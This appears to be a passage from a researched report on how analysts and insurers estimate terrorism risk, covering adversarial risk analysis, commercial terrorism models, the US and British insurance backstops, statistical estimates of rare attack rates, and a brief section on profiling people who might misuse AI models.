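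The forecast matters more in a second example. A defender has divided resources equally between two sites, so an attack on either has a 50% chance of failing. The attacker doesn't know how the resources are divided, and the defender believes the attacker thinks site 1 is the stronger. The attacker will see any resources the defender now moves, and may draw conclusions from the move. Rios and Rios Insua calculate that the defender should move 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2. The forecast probability that the attacker will then choose site 2 is 94%, and the attack has about a 63% chance of failing.

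This plan relies on the attacker being wrong about which site is weaker. An attacker who learned the truth would go to site 1, where the attack now has only a 35% chance of failing. Dividing the resources equally guarantees a 50% chance of failure against any attacker. Moving them is better only if the attacker will choose site 2 more than half the time, and a spy or a leaked document could suddenly change that choice.

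This reasoning also takes a lot of computing. The two-site example involved only one attack but used 25 million draws, 5,000 for each of another 5,000. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) develops ways to find the best defense in games with several stages, where the number of combinations grows much faster.

### Where the attacker's values come from

The values in these examples are invented. A government could replace them with experts' judgments, but it would be asking much the same people who supplied the probabilities for the 2006 assessment. Rios and Rios Insua argue that separating the attacker's goals from the attacker's beliefs helps, because different experts know about each. Separating the two also saves the experts from having to revise every attack probability each time officials consider another defense.

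Changing the invented values in the two-target example shows how much the results depend on them. Suppose the attacker's maximum possible value for target 1 is 2 or 4, instead of 3. Without protection, the share of attacks on target 1 hardly changes (89% or 95%, instead of 93%). With protection, the share is zero if the maximum is 2 and 57% if it is 4. The attacker's response to the defense, which was the reason for using the method, is therefore the result most sensitive to the guessed values. If a successful attack on target 2 causes a loss of 150, the expected loss with protection could be anywhere from 18.6 to 30.

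Rios and Rios Insua advise analysts to test whether the recommended defense changes when they change the vague distributions, and to gather more intelligence if it does. The same test makes sense for the attacker's values. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated a way to assess attackers' preferences from evidence, using stand-in intelligence data. This is more promising than asking experts for a number, though stand-in data can't show how well the method would work on a real group that conceals its aims.

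Critics may also doubt that terrorists choose the best attack for their goals. Rios and Rios Insua reply by citing research that terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they can do significant damage with a high chance of success. This is good evidence against treating them as irrational, but it doesn't show that they compare options as consistently as the calculation assumes.

The method can account for some mistakes by attackers. An attacker who misjudges the chance of success still chooses sensibly given those false beliefs, and the defender can put a distribution on the beliefs. If half the attackers in the two-target example fail to notice that target 1 is protected, they will choose it as often as they did before it was protected, which raises its overall share from 40% to 67%. If target 2 is worth 150, the expected loss falls from 22 to 16.7, because more attackers choose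 the protected target, where they will probably fail.

Attackers who choose badly given their own beliefs need a different model. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema had earlier proposed making the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value to the attacker. If the attacker values target 1 at 1.75, the middle of the range, then under this rule 72% of attacks are aimed at target 1 without protection and 47% with protection. Rios and Rios Insua correctly object that a rational attacker would always take the best option, but the rule may be more realistic for attackers who sometimes don't.

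Banks and colleagues suggest combining several models of how the attacker decides. For example, a defender might assign a probability of one third each to an attacker who looks for an equilibrium, one who follows a habit and one who reasons at level 1, but would have to justify those probabilities.

If only one of several types of attacker will attack, the defender can take a weighted average over the types, as in the marshals example. Several attackers acting at once are harder to model, because three attackers with 10 options each have 1,000 combinations of actions, and their choices may depend on one another. Analysts can reduce the work by assuming that the attackers choose independently, but this leaves out groups that cooperate or copy each other.

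When attacks are frequent, records of them can replace some of the guesswork. Banks and colleagues describe a standard formula that adds a starting weight to the number of past attacks of each kind, then divides by the total. If each of two targets has a starting weight of 1, and the first has been attacked eight times and the second twice, the forecast probability that the next attack is on the first target is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%. But past attackers were responding to past defenses, so this forecast, like fixed probabilities, doesn't account for how attackers would respond if the defender changed something.

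None of these calculations can identify an attack the analyst has not listed. Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category for unknown scenarios doesn't help much, because nobody can work out how attractive an unknown attack would be. The National Research Council recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win using only the attackers' resources and information. It considered this a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked. Red teaming doesn't show how to divide a budget among defenses, so it works best as a way to find new attacks to add to a model that can.

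### Evidence from behavior

Experiments give some support to the level-k approach. Banks and colleagues cite work from the 1990s by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, who found that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. They also cite a large body of research in which people did not behave as game theory prescribes. These results justify stopping after two or three levels when the opponents are ordinary people. They are weaker evidence about a terrorist group or an intelligence service that can spend months planning one operation.

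Researchers have applied adversarial risk analysis to Somali piracy, convoys at risk of ambush, railway security and cybersecurity. The overview by Banks and colleagues reports that the recommended defenses tend to be more robust than those from an equilibrium, because they allow for errors in the estimates of what the attacker wants. This helps with planning, but a robust plan can still come from a poor forecast, and the overview doesn't report any case in which someone compared the forecasts with the attacks that followed.

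Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Such comparisons help identify which assumptions drive a recommendation. This one can't establish which method best predicts smugglers' behavior, because the example was only illustrative.

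### Profiles of people who might misuse AI

There appear to be few direct applications of adversarial risk analysis to the misuse of AI models. Before 2025, researchers had used it to protect classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) from people who alter the data to cause errors. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), a paper on making systems built with language models safer, cites adversarial risk analysis but concentrates on strategies that don't need probabilities.

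Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify which attackers they are worried about before they test a model for dangerous uses. Zhang proposes profiling attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang derives from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

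A test result can mean little without such a profile. Zhang cites Anthropic's February 2026 statement that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A novice working alone might get much less help from the same model, so a trial with novices could not establish whether the model would help a state program.

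All six attributes describe what attackers can do, not what they want. In the two-target example, a profile would help estimate the 30% and 20% chances of success, but not how much the attacker values each target. Two groups with the same skills, money and patience could have the same profile even if one wanted to extort a hospital and the other to start an epidemic. To forecast how attackers would respond to a safeguard, a developer would need to add their goals, which are uncertain.

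Zhang is most concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse by withdrawing access or improving its filters, which is the last move in a defender-attacker-defender model. A developer that releases the weights gives up that move, because it can't recall the copies or see how people use them. Others can still respond, for example by distributing vaccines or repairing vulnerable software, but the developer must make its main decision before it knows which attackers will download the model.

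## How insurers' terrorism models estimate losses

Insurers that sell terrorism cover must price it, even if they know little about attackers' goals. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers hardly tried. General policies normally covered terrorism at no extra cost, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2022), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which is Congress's research staff.

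The September 11 attacks caused a far larger insured loss than any earlier act of terrorism. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, put the property damage and interrupted business at about $21 billion in 2005 dollars, 21 times the figure for the next most expensive attack, a bomb near the NatWest tower in London. Workers' compensation (insurance for employees hurt or killed at work) and other kinds of cover bring the total to $35.6 billion. *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper from the modeling company Risk Management Solutions (RMS), gives a figure of more than $40 billion.

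Most of this loss came from a site of about 16 acres. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by spreading its policies along a coast, but one attack can destroy neighboring towers and the businesses inside them, and kill or injure the people who work there. Nobody had modeled how much insured value had built up in central Manhattan. After the attacks, terrorism cover became expensive or unavailable. RMS reports that the rating agency Fitch downgraded more than $4 billion of commercial mortgage securities because property owners could not get the cover.

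Reinsurers responded to Hurricane Andrew by putting new money into hurricane cover. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe risk expert at RMS, wrote that they were much more reluctant to do so for American terrorism. In *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005), he attributed some of this caution to the short record of attacks and to insurers' unfamiliarity with ways of estimating the risk.

### The British and American backstops

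Britain had faced a similar crisis in 1992, when an Irish Republican Army (IRA) bomb near the Baltic Exchange in London killed three people and did about £800 million of damage. Within months, major European reinsurers announced that their standard policies would exclude terrorism from January 1993. The British government then backed a reinsurance scheme, Pool Re, which collects premiums from insurers. Under the original arrangement, according to Mitchell and Silke, the government effectively agreed to pay 90% of any claims that those premiums did not cover.

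The United States followed with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. The government reimburses insurers for part of a very large loss. Unlike a private reinsurer, it charges no premium for this (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack and the industry's terrorism losses for the year exceed $200 million, according to Baird Webel of the Congressional Research Service, as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Housing and Insurance Subcommittee Examines the Functions of the Terrorism Risk Insurance*. To be certified, the attack must have caused more than $5 million in losses. Each insurer bears a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, and the government pays 80% of its losses above that. The regulatory website PolicyRisk lists a limit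 of $100 billion a year, beyond which Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums last year and owes $700 million after a certified attack. It pays the first $200 million, which is 20% of those premiums, and the government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million, or $400 million. The insurer still loses $300 million, so it has good reason to know how much it has insured on one street.

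No certified attack has ever triggered the federal terrorism insurance program, which expires at the end of 2027. The House passed an extension to 2034 in June 2026, and the Senate passed a different version on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and they disagreed over key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

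### Three models, three lists of targets

Terrorism models follow the same steps as hurricane models, but they start from a list of possible targets. They simulate every suitable type of attack on each target and estimate the injuries and building damage.

Insurers mainly use three terrorism models. RMS released the most popular one in 2003. The other two are Touchstone, from AIR (now part of Verisk), and Sunstone, which belongs to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. Mitchell and Silke's comparison of the three relies on the owners' technical documents, which date from 2012 to 2021. Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, but the comparison is at least as critical of Sunstone as of the other two.

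| | RMS | Touchstone | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 7,000 | About 300,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Area with attack probabilities | Major cities in seven countries | United States | Worldwide, with gaps |
| Conventional bombs | 272–10,000 kg | 226–23,000 kg | Under 25 to 10,000 kg |
| Shootings and truck rammings | No | No | Yes |
| Source of probabilities | Past attacks, difficulty, rates of interdiction and rankings of cities | Panels of security experts, with past attacks | Past attacks weighted by age, adjusted by experts |
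| Damage from a bomb | Varies with a building's height, age, construction and use | Also allows for the density of surrounding buildings | Depends only on distance |

All the models assign attacks to listed targets, so a building far from any target has almost no modeled loss. RMS includes only places whose destruction would cause great damage and have symbolic importance. Its white paper gives the number of targets as 9,800, while Mitchell and Silke give 7,000. Sunstone's list is far longer by either count and includes small council offices and rural railway stations. Sunstone ranks its targets by their symbolic value and by how much shock, disruption and physical hazard an attack would cause.

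Whether an insurer needs a short list or a long one depends on which losses it wants to estimate. A reinsurer that pays only after a loss passes $500 million can ignore a small bomb at a council office. An insurer that pays the first losses can't, because many such attacks in a year may add up. RMS and AIR exclude small bombs on the grounds that they are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. As a result, their models leave out the shootings and truck attacks that have been common in Western countries in recent years, which can close a shopping street for days but do little damage to buildings.

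Sunstone estimates damage by drawing rings around the explosion and applying a percentage loss to everything in each ring, from 100% near the center to 1% at the edge. In a 50% ring, a $100 million office building loses $50 million, whether it is a modern steel tower or an old brick block. RMS and Touchstone would calculate the loss separately for each type of building and include the chance of collapse.

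Engineers can test this part of a model against experiments and past explosions, so it is better supported than the attack rates. Even so, the estimated loss can depend on exactly where a bomb goes off. Woo describes an 800-pound car bomb that exploded about 25 meters short of the entrance to the Marriott Hotel in Jakarta in 2003. Blast modeling suggested that the damage would have cost about one and a half times as much if the bomb had gone off at the entrance. None of the three models allows an ordinary fire to spread beyond the immediate target.

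The models also search an insurer's records for places where it has insured too much, usually within a circle 250 meters in radius. Suppose it insures two $500 million towers 300 meters apart. A circle centered halfway between them contains both, and the insurer learns that one bomb could put $1 billion at risk. Sunstone and Touchstone look for such a center. RMS's method covers the map with a grid of non-overlapping circles, so the towers may fall in different circles, or one may fall in a gap.

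### Where the attack rates come from

Sunstone starts with attacks recorded in the Global Terrorism Database. It divides the world into eight zones and, for each zone, gives every combination of attack and target a score based on the age of past cases:

| Time since the attack | Weight |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 0.65 |
| 5–10 years | 0.25 |
| 10–25 years | 0.08 |
| More than 25 years | 0.02 |

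Mitchell and Silke give the example of a zone with two small bombings of police stations, one in 2018 and one in 1990. While the 2018 bombing is less than five years old, the score is 0.65 + 0.02 = 0.67. If the scores of all the combinations in the zone add up to 33.5, small bombings of police stations make up 0.67 / 33.5, or 2%, of the total. If the zone also had 100 attacks in the past year, the estimated rate is 2% of 100, or two such bombings a year. Experts can then raise or lower that estimate by up to 20%, to between 1.6 and 2.4.

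This method is easy to follow, but it creates sudden jumps. On the fifth anniversary of the 2018 bombing, the score drops to 0.27. If nothing else changes, the expected number of bombings falls from two a year to about 0.8, and the experts' 20% adjustment is too small to make up the difference. The total is also sensitive to one unusually quiet or violent year. A combination that has never occurred would score zero, and a percentage adjustment cannot raise a zero, so Sunstone must obtain its rates for attacks such as nuclear explosions in some other way.

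More seriously, the database mostly contains attacks that terrorists carried out, not plots that police stopped. If police go from stopping nine plots out of 10 to stopping five, the number of recorded attacks rises fivefold even though terrorists are attempting just as many as before. Sunstone has no numerical input for the share of plots that police stop.

RMS estimates how often attacks succeed separately from the form they take. Given a successful attack somewhere in a country, its model estimates the relative likelihood of each scenario from the likelihoods of the weapon, the city and the type of target. A simplified version multiplies these three likelihoods. In an invented example, 30% of successful attacks use a car bomb, 40% take place in New York and 5% hit hotels, so a car bombing of a New York hotel has a conditional probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.006. If one attack succeeds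 every 10 years on average, the yearly rate of such bombings is 0.0006. If the bombing would cost $2 billion, it adds $1.2 million to the average annual loss.

Doubling the overall frequency of attacks would double each city's average loss without changing its share of the national total. New York's share therefore depends on the conditional probabilities and the value of its buildings.

For conventional weapons, RMS estimates the likelihood of each type of attack from its past frequency, its difficulty and how often the authorities stop it, all of which make smaller attacks more likely. It ranks cities mainly by population, economic output and known plans to attack them, including what captured terrorists have told interrogators. It ranks target types by past attacks around the world. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks have been too rare for this approach, so RMS uses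 an event tree that starts with the difficulty of obtaining the material, much as DHS did in its bioterrorism assessment.

AIR relied more on experts and used the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see the others' answers and then revise their own. People with backgrounds in the FBI, the CIA and the defense and energy departments broke each kind of plot into steps, then estimated the skill, money and time each step required and its chance of success. They did this separately for Islamist extremists, state-sponsored groups and domestic terrorists. The panels could account for foiled plots, which Sunstone's calculation cannot do, but an insurer cannot easily check the panels' estimates.

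These descriptions don't show how much the three models' prices would differ. Mitchell and Silke propose running the models on the same set of insured properties as the next step. They found that the models had changed little since their release. The latest revisions they mention are RMS's version 4.3 in October 2020 and Touchstone's 2021 update, which improved how Touchstone models explosions in dense cities.

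### Woo's argument that governments control the risk

A common objection to all these models is that nobody can predict human violence. Woo replies that terrorism is a controlled process, in which governments respond to attackers and so limit how often they succeed. The argument assumes that attackers look for the most damage they can do for the least effort, that large plots tend to leak, and that a successful attack provokes a crackdown.

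Woo supports the first premise with cases in which terrorists avoided strong defenses. After terrorists bombed two US embassies in 1998, the United States spent several hundred million dollars protecting the others. In 2003, terrorists scouted the US embassy in Istanbul but bombed the British consulate and a bank instead. The Istanbul case is good evidence because the scouting shows that the terrorists had considered the better-defended target, but it does not show that they chose whatever would cause the greatest loss.

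Woo's own comparison with the IRA shows that some groups don't want to cause heavy casualties. The IRA could carry out huge bombings in London but often gave telephone warnings, because heavy casualties would have reduced its support. The premise therefore fits al-Qaeda, the group Woo had in mind, much better than it fits terrorists in general.

RMS defends the assumption that attackers choose their targets well as cautious, since attackers who choose badly will do less damage. That is true of the national total if the number of attacks stays the same, but it may not be true for an insurer whose policies are all in smaller cities. If attackers are less drawn to New York than the model assumes, that insurer's losses will be higher than the model predicts, even if the country's are lower.

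The second premise is that larger plots are more likely to be stopped. RMS makes the chance of interdiction depend on the number of people involved, because each has relatives and friends who may talk, and messages that the authorities may intercept. If each member independently has a 20% chance of giving the plot away, one person escapes detection 80% of the time, two people 64%, and 10 people only 11%. RMS cites Osama bin Laden's instruction that attacks on the United States should involve no more than 10 people. This suggests that he thought large plots were risky, though it doesn't confirm the rates in the model.

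Plotters' chances of being detected may not be independent. RMS points out that the two Boston Marathon bombers in 2013 were brothers, so only one family might have talked. In the example, their chance of escaping detection might have been closer to 80% than to 64%. The September 11 plot had 19 hijackers and still went undetected. Security is much tighter now, but a small chance of success matters a great deal for large plots because they can do the most damage.

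The premise implies that lone attackers are the hardest to stop, as RMS acknowledges. By its count, only three major plotters in the United States escaped interdiction between September 11 and the Boston bombing. Richard Reid and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab carried bombs onto airliners, and Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square. Each tried to carry out the attack alone. All three bombs failed, so losses in those years were low partly because of bad bomb-making as well as counterterrorism.

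This fits Woo's theory, on which the model is based, but the model leaves out many of the attacks that the theory predicts are most likely to evade the authorities. Its smallest bomb weighs about 600 pounds, so it doesn't cover devices like those Reid and Abdulmutallab carried, even though RMS warns that a small bomb on a plane can be devastating.

The third premise matters most to an insurer worried about several losses in one year. Woo argues that governments tighten security so much after a major attack that three or more major attacks at separate times in a year are extremely unlikely. Hurricanes, by contrast, can strike again within weeks, and four hit Florida in 2004.

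Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that major attacks occur at an average rate of 0.5 a year. If they are independent, the chance of at least two in a year is about 9%. If the first attack causes a crackdown that cuts the rate to 0.1 for the rest of the year, that chance falls to about 2%. The chance of at least one attack is 39% in both cases, because the crackdown begins only after the first attack, which could itself cause losses on the scale of September 11.

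British history gives this premise mixed support. RMS credits the laws that followed the London bombings of July 7, 2005 with curbing radicalization, but doesn't compare the results with what would have happened without them. Its list of plots that the authorities failed to stop includes another attempt on London's transport system two weeks after those bombings. The IRA bombed London's Docklands in February 1996 and a shopping area in Manchester that June, and both attacks are among the 10 most expensive on Mitchell and Silke's list. Two attacks in a year don't contradict Woo's claim about three, but they show that a determined group can succeed again within months against a capable government.

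Crackdowns should also work less well against lone attackers, who may have no accomplices to inform on them and need little time to prepare. Woo concedes that minor attacks may occur "more or less haphazardly". The argument is therefore reasonable for large, organized plots in countries with effective security services, but it gives insurers much less reason to expect a limit on the number of shootings or small bombings.

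RMS accepts that its approach only works where governments are effective. It describes terrorism insurance in Western countries as cover against the failure of counterterrorism, and considers the risk impossible to model where security forces are weak, except for a few heavily guarded properties. When critics asked what would happen if governments cut their counterterrorism spending, RMS replied that governments would find the money once the threat rose. This seems plausible after an attack, but is less reassuring before one, when officials may not have noticed the threat.

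### RMS's figures for the United States

RMS published its white paper around late 2013, while Congress was considering whether to renew the federal program, and urged policymakers to use terrorism models in their decision. The company sells such a model, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the risk was serious and measurable.

The model then simulated over 90,000 attacks of 35 types. New York accounted for 41% of the average annual loss in the United States, followed by Chicago at 15%, Los Angeles at 8%, San Francisco at 7% and Washington at 5%. These shares partly reflect the high value of property in those cities. They also follow from the assumption that terrorists prefer famous targets in large cities, so they are not independent evidence for that assumption.

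RMS found that terrorism losses were comparable with those from severe winter storms, tornadoes and hail at return periods of 100 to 500 years, and with those from hurricanes and earthquakes at longer return periods. The comparison assumes that terrorists strike when workplaces are full, while earthquakes can happen at any hour. This is sensible because attackers can choose the time, but it raises the estimates for terrorism. The figures also exclude the effects of policy terms and whether property owners had bought terrorism cover, so they overstate what insurers would have paid.

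The model's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the yearly loss (a measure of how widely it varies) divided by its average, is almost six. An insurer with an average annual loss of $10 million would have a standard deviation of nearly $60 million. An insurer whose only risk is a loss of fixed size that occurs once every 36 years on average would have a coefficient of exactly six. The model's coefficient describes how much losses would vary if its rates were correct. To account for the possibility that the rates are wrong, an insurer would need something like Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves.

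RMS also writes that yearly losses from conventional attacks vary less than those from natural disasters. This is compatible with a coefficient of almost six if most of the variation comes from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which made up about 47,000 of the simulated events.

| Simulated attack | Loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5-kiloton nuclear explosion, Chicago | $530 billion | 300,000 |
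| 75 kg of anthrax slurry, Philadelphia | $216 billion | 60,000 |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb", New York | $127 billion | Few |
| 1 kg of anthrax slurry, Philadelphia | $44 billion | 10,000 |
| 1,000 kg of sarin gas, New York | $17 billion | 2,000 |

These are the losses if the attack happens. RMS says the frequency of the most severe attacks is extremely low but gives no figure, so a reader cannot work out how much these attacks add to the average loss.

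Terrorism policies almost always exclude such attacks, partly because the losses would be so large. American property and casualty insurers then had a combined surplus (the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe) of about $600 billion. The Chicago explosion alone would have used up most of that surplus and cost more than five times the federal program's $100 billion limit.

An insurer can reduce its exposure to truck bombs by limiting what it covers within 250 meters of a landmark, but wind can carry anthrax or radioactive dust across a city. The cost of such an attack also depends heavily on what officials decide afterwards. A dirty bomb might kill few people and leave most buildings standing, yet RMS puts the loss at $127 billion because businesses would have to stay closed until the area met strict decontamination standards. Public fear could keep them closed for longer. An insurer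 would have to predict all of this, and also estimate how often such attacks happen from an event tree, with almost no past cases to check it against.

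## Estimating how often rare attacks will happen

A long period without attacks can rule out a high attack rate, but not a moderate one. Suppose a country has gone 25 years without a certain kind of attack, and that such attacks happen independently at a constant yearly rate, λ. The chance of 25 years without an attack is then e^(−25λ). This is 5% when λ is about 0.12 and smaller at any higher rate, so 0.12 is the 95% upper bound on λ. At that rate, there would be roughly one attack every eight years, and a 70% chance of at least one in the next decade. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

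Some analysts use a simpler rule and estimate the rate as one divided by the length of the record, as if the first event were about to happen. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, warned that this gives a pessimistic estimate but not an upper limit. After 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a catastrophic accident, the rule would give a rate of 1 in 500 per reactor-year. But if the true rate were 1 in 300, there would still be a 19% chance of no such accident in 500 reactor-years.

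Even the bound of 0.12 attacks a year depends on the rate staying constant. If the rate was 0.02 a year for the first 20 years and 0.3 for the last five, the chance of no attacks in all 25 is about 15%. A record of 25 years without an attack is therefore compatible with a present rate more than twice the bound. An analyst who thinks that only the last five years resemble the present can use only those years, which raises the bound to 0.6 and makes it almost useless. Threats do change in this way. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of research on terrorism risk, cites a study of nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008. In that study, groups tended to attack more often as they grew and gained experience.

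### Counting plots that failed

In near-miss analysis, researchers add foiled and failed plots to the record of attacks and estimate how many of them might have succeeded. Of the plots against the United States listed in the Heritage Foundation's *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11*, four succeeded. Luck or private citizens stopped three, including Richard Reid's attempt to blow up an airliner, and law enforcement stopped the other 53 early.

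Suppose each of the three near misses had a 50% chance of success, and each of the 53 plots had a 5% chance of getting past the police. The expected number of successes is then 4 + 1.5 + 2.65, or about eight, twice the four that occurred. With a 1% chance for the 53, the total is about six, and with a 20% chance it is about 16. The result therefore depends mostly on the plots furthest from completion, whose chance of success is hardest to judge. An insurer would also have to guess how much damage each plot would have done.

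Some foiled plots were sting operations in which undercover agents supplied a fake bomb, and the suspects might never have got that far alone. Counting only plots that led to convictions would remove some doubtful cases, but the count would depend partly on which cases prosecutors brought.

Some plots never come to light. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, found that nobody had published a comprehensive list of unsuccessful plots, and even a complete list of known plots would leave out those abandoned unnoticed. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, pointed out that the number of plots under way at any time also depends on how long they last. With six new plots a year, about three are under way at any time if plots last six months on average, and about 12 if they last two years.

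Abandoned plots matter little to an insurer if similar plotters will keep giving up. They matter much more if a new tool helps some of those plotters finish, because the insurer could not tell from the list of known plots how many people had been giving up.

### Asking experts

Commercial terrorism models can use experts' estimates of the overall chance of an attack. RAND's 2005 study reproduced the odds of "macroterrorism" that RMS's experts gave for 2004. RMS defined macroterrorism as attacks capable of causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, more than 500 injuries or massively symbolic damage. The experts produced three outlooks, and the model converted each into expected deaths for every major city.

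| | Reduced threat | Standard | Enhanced threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack by al-Qaeda | 33% | 33% | 40% |
| Chance of an attack by another foreign group | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism by al-Qaeda | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected deaths a year, New York | 221 | 304 | 401 |
| Expected deaths a year, Jersey City | 0.004 | 2 | 5 |

New York's figure varies by less than a factor of two, but Jersey City's varies by a factor of more than 1,000 because almost all of its modeled deaths come from kinds of attack that the reduced outlook leaves out. An insurer with policies in New York could therefore tolerate much more disagreement among the experts than one with policies in Jersey City.

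These odds are hard to check. If the two chances in the standard outlook are independent, the chance of at least one attack in the year was about 45%. A year without an attack was therefore more likely than not, and an insurer could learn almost nothing from it about the experts' accuracy. Five such years in a row would have only a 5% chance if the odds stayed the same, but experts revise their odds as the threat changes. Anyone scoring the forecasts would also have to decide whether a bomb that failed to explode on an airliner counts as an attack "capable of" killing more than 100 people.

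### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Small attacks happen often enough that statisticians can extrapolate from them to larger ones. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated the probability that an attack as deadly as September 11 would happen somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. They removed September 11 from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks, which left the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, as the largest, with about 500 deaths. They fitted curves to the attacks that killed at least 10 people and extended the curves to 2,749 deaths, the toll in New York.

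One of the curves was a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is proportional to x^(−1.4). An attack 10 times as deadly is then about 25 times as rare. On this curve, each deadly attack had a chance of about 0.000027 of killing 2,749 people or more. The chance of at least one such attack among all those in the database was

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 30%

Clauset and Woodard also tried two curves in which probability falls faster as attacks get very large. For each curve, they drew 10,000 random samples from the database and refitted the curve to each one, to see how much the result depended on a few large attacks. They then forecast the chance of another such attack in 2012–2021 for three possible numbers of deadly attacks a year.

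| Curve | 1968–2007 | 90% interval | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 20–41% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The data could not show which curve was right. When Clauset and Woodard used an algorithm to choose where the power law begins, instead of fixing it at 10 deaths, the estimate rose to 35%, with an interval of 18% to 67%. They gave the range as 11% to 35%. But a version that fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon gave 56%, so the choice of method matters more than that range suggests. An 11% chance over 40 years corresponds to one such attack every 340 years, and a 56% chance corresponds to one every 50 years.

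All the versions support the paper's main conclusion, that September 11 was not a freak event by the standards of earlier terrorism. They are less useful for forecasting, because a forecast depends even more on the number of attacks than on the curve. That number rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A forecaster in 2012 would have had to predict the course of such wars to choose a column in the table.

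The method also treats all attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so it counts a roadside bomb in Iraq as evidence about hijackings in America. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption when they discussed the paper. Clauset and Woodard agreed that it could not hold in detail or over very long periods, but argued that it fitted the worldwide data. They got similar results using only attacks before September 11, which supports the assumption. The assumption would fail if a new technology made very large attacks easier without changing the number of small ones.

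The curves would also be hard for an insurer to use, because they describe deaths anywhere in the world rather than insured losses. The Sinjar bombings, for example, were among the deadliest attacks in the database but probably cost insurers very little.

### Combining estimates that disagree

RAND looked for a single estimate that would work reasonably well whichever of RMS's three outlooks was closest to the truth. DHS had $675 million in grants to divide among cities in 2004, so RAND estimated each city's share of the national risk rather than the expected number of attacks.

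The researchers chose the shares *r* that made this sum as small as possible:

Σ (c − r)², counting only cases where c > r

Here *c* is a city's share of expected deaths in one outlook, and the sum runs over every city and all three outlooks. The formula penalizes only underestimates, because RAND considered it worse to leave a city unprepared than to give it too much. It also penalizes one large error more than several small ones.

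New York accounted for about 59%, 63% and 68% of the expected deaths in the three outlooks, and 67% in the combined estimate. Thirty-two of the 47 urban areas had almost no share in the combined estimate. If DHS had divided its funding according to that estimate, those 32 would have received less than $70,000 in total.

RAND tested the combined estimate against thousands of invented "true" distributions of risk, each made by multiplying or dividing every city's RMS figure by a random factor of up to 100. The combined estimate had the smallest underestimates on average. A much simpler measure, a city's population multiplied by its population density, came fairly close, while population alone did little better than random numbers. When RAND built the "true" distributions around the simple measure instead, that measure did best when the random factors were small and about as well as the combined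 estimate when they were large.

The first test favored the combined estimate because both relied on the same RMS figures, as RAND acknowledged. The second is better evidence and suggests that a government could use population and density to allocate long-term grants without buying a terrorism model. But this simple measure would not change when officials learned of a new threat or improved a city's defenses.

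The study is less useful for dealing with disagreements between models, because all three outlooks came from the same RMS model. If RMS had left out an important kind of attack, every outlook would share the error, and averaging them would not remove it. Insurers also need to know whether the overall attack rate is right in order to set prices, and the cities' shares can't be used to check that.

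### What nuclear insurers' prices implied

Some writers on AI insurance cite nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters with hardly any data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says nuclear insurers' pricing was "remarkably accurate" by the 1970s. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives figures, citing a 1981 Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on the feasibility of an insurance pool for reactor decommissioning costs. According to the paper, the report found that premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents reportedly found the insurers' figure more accurate.

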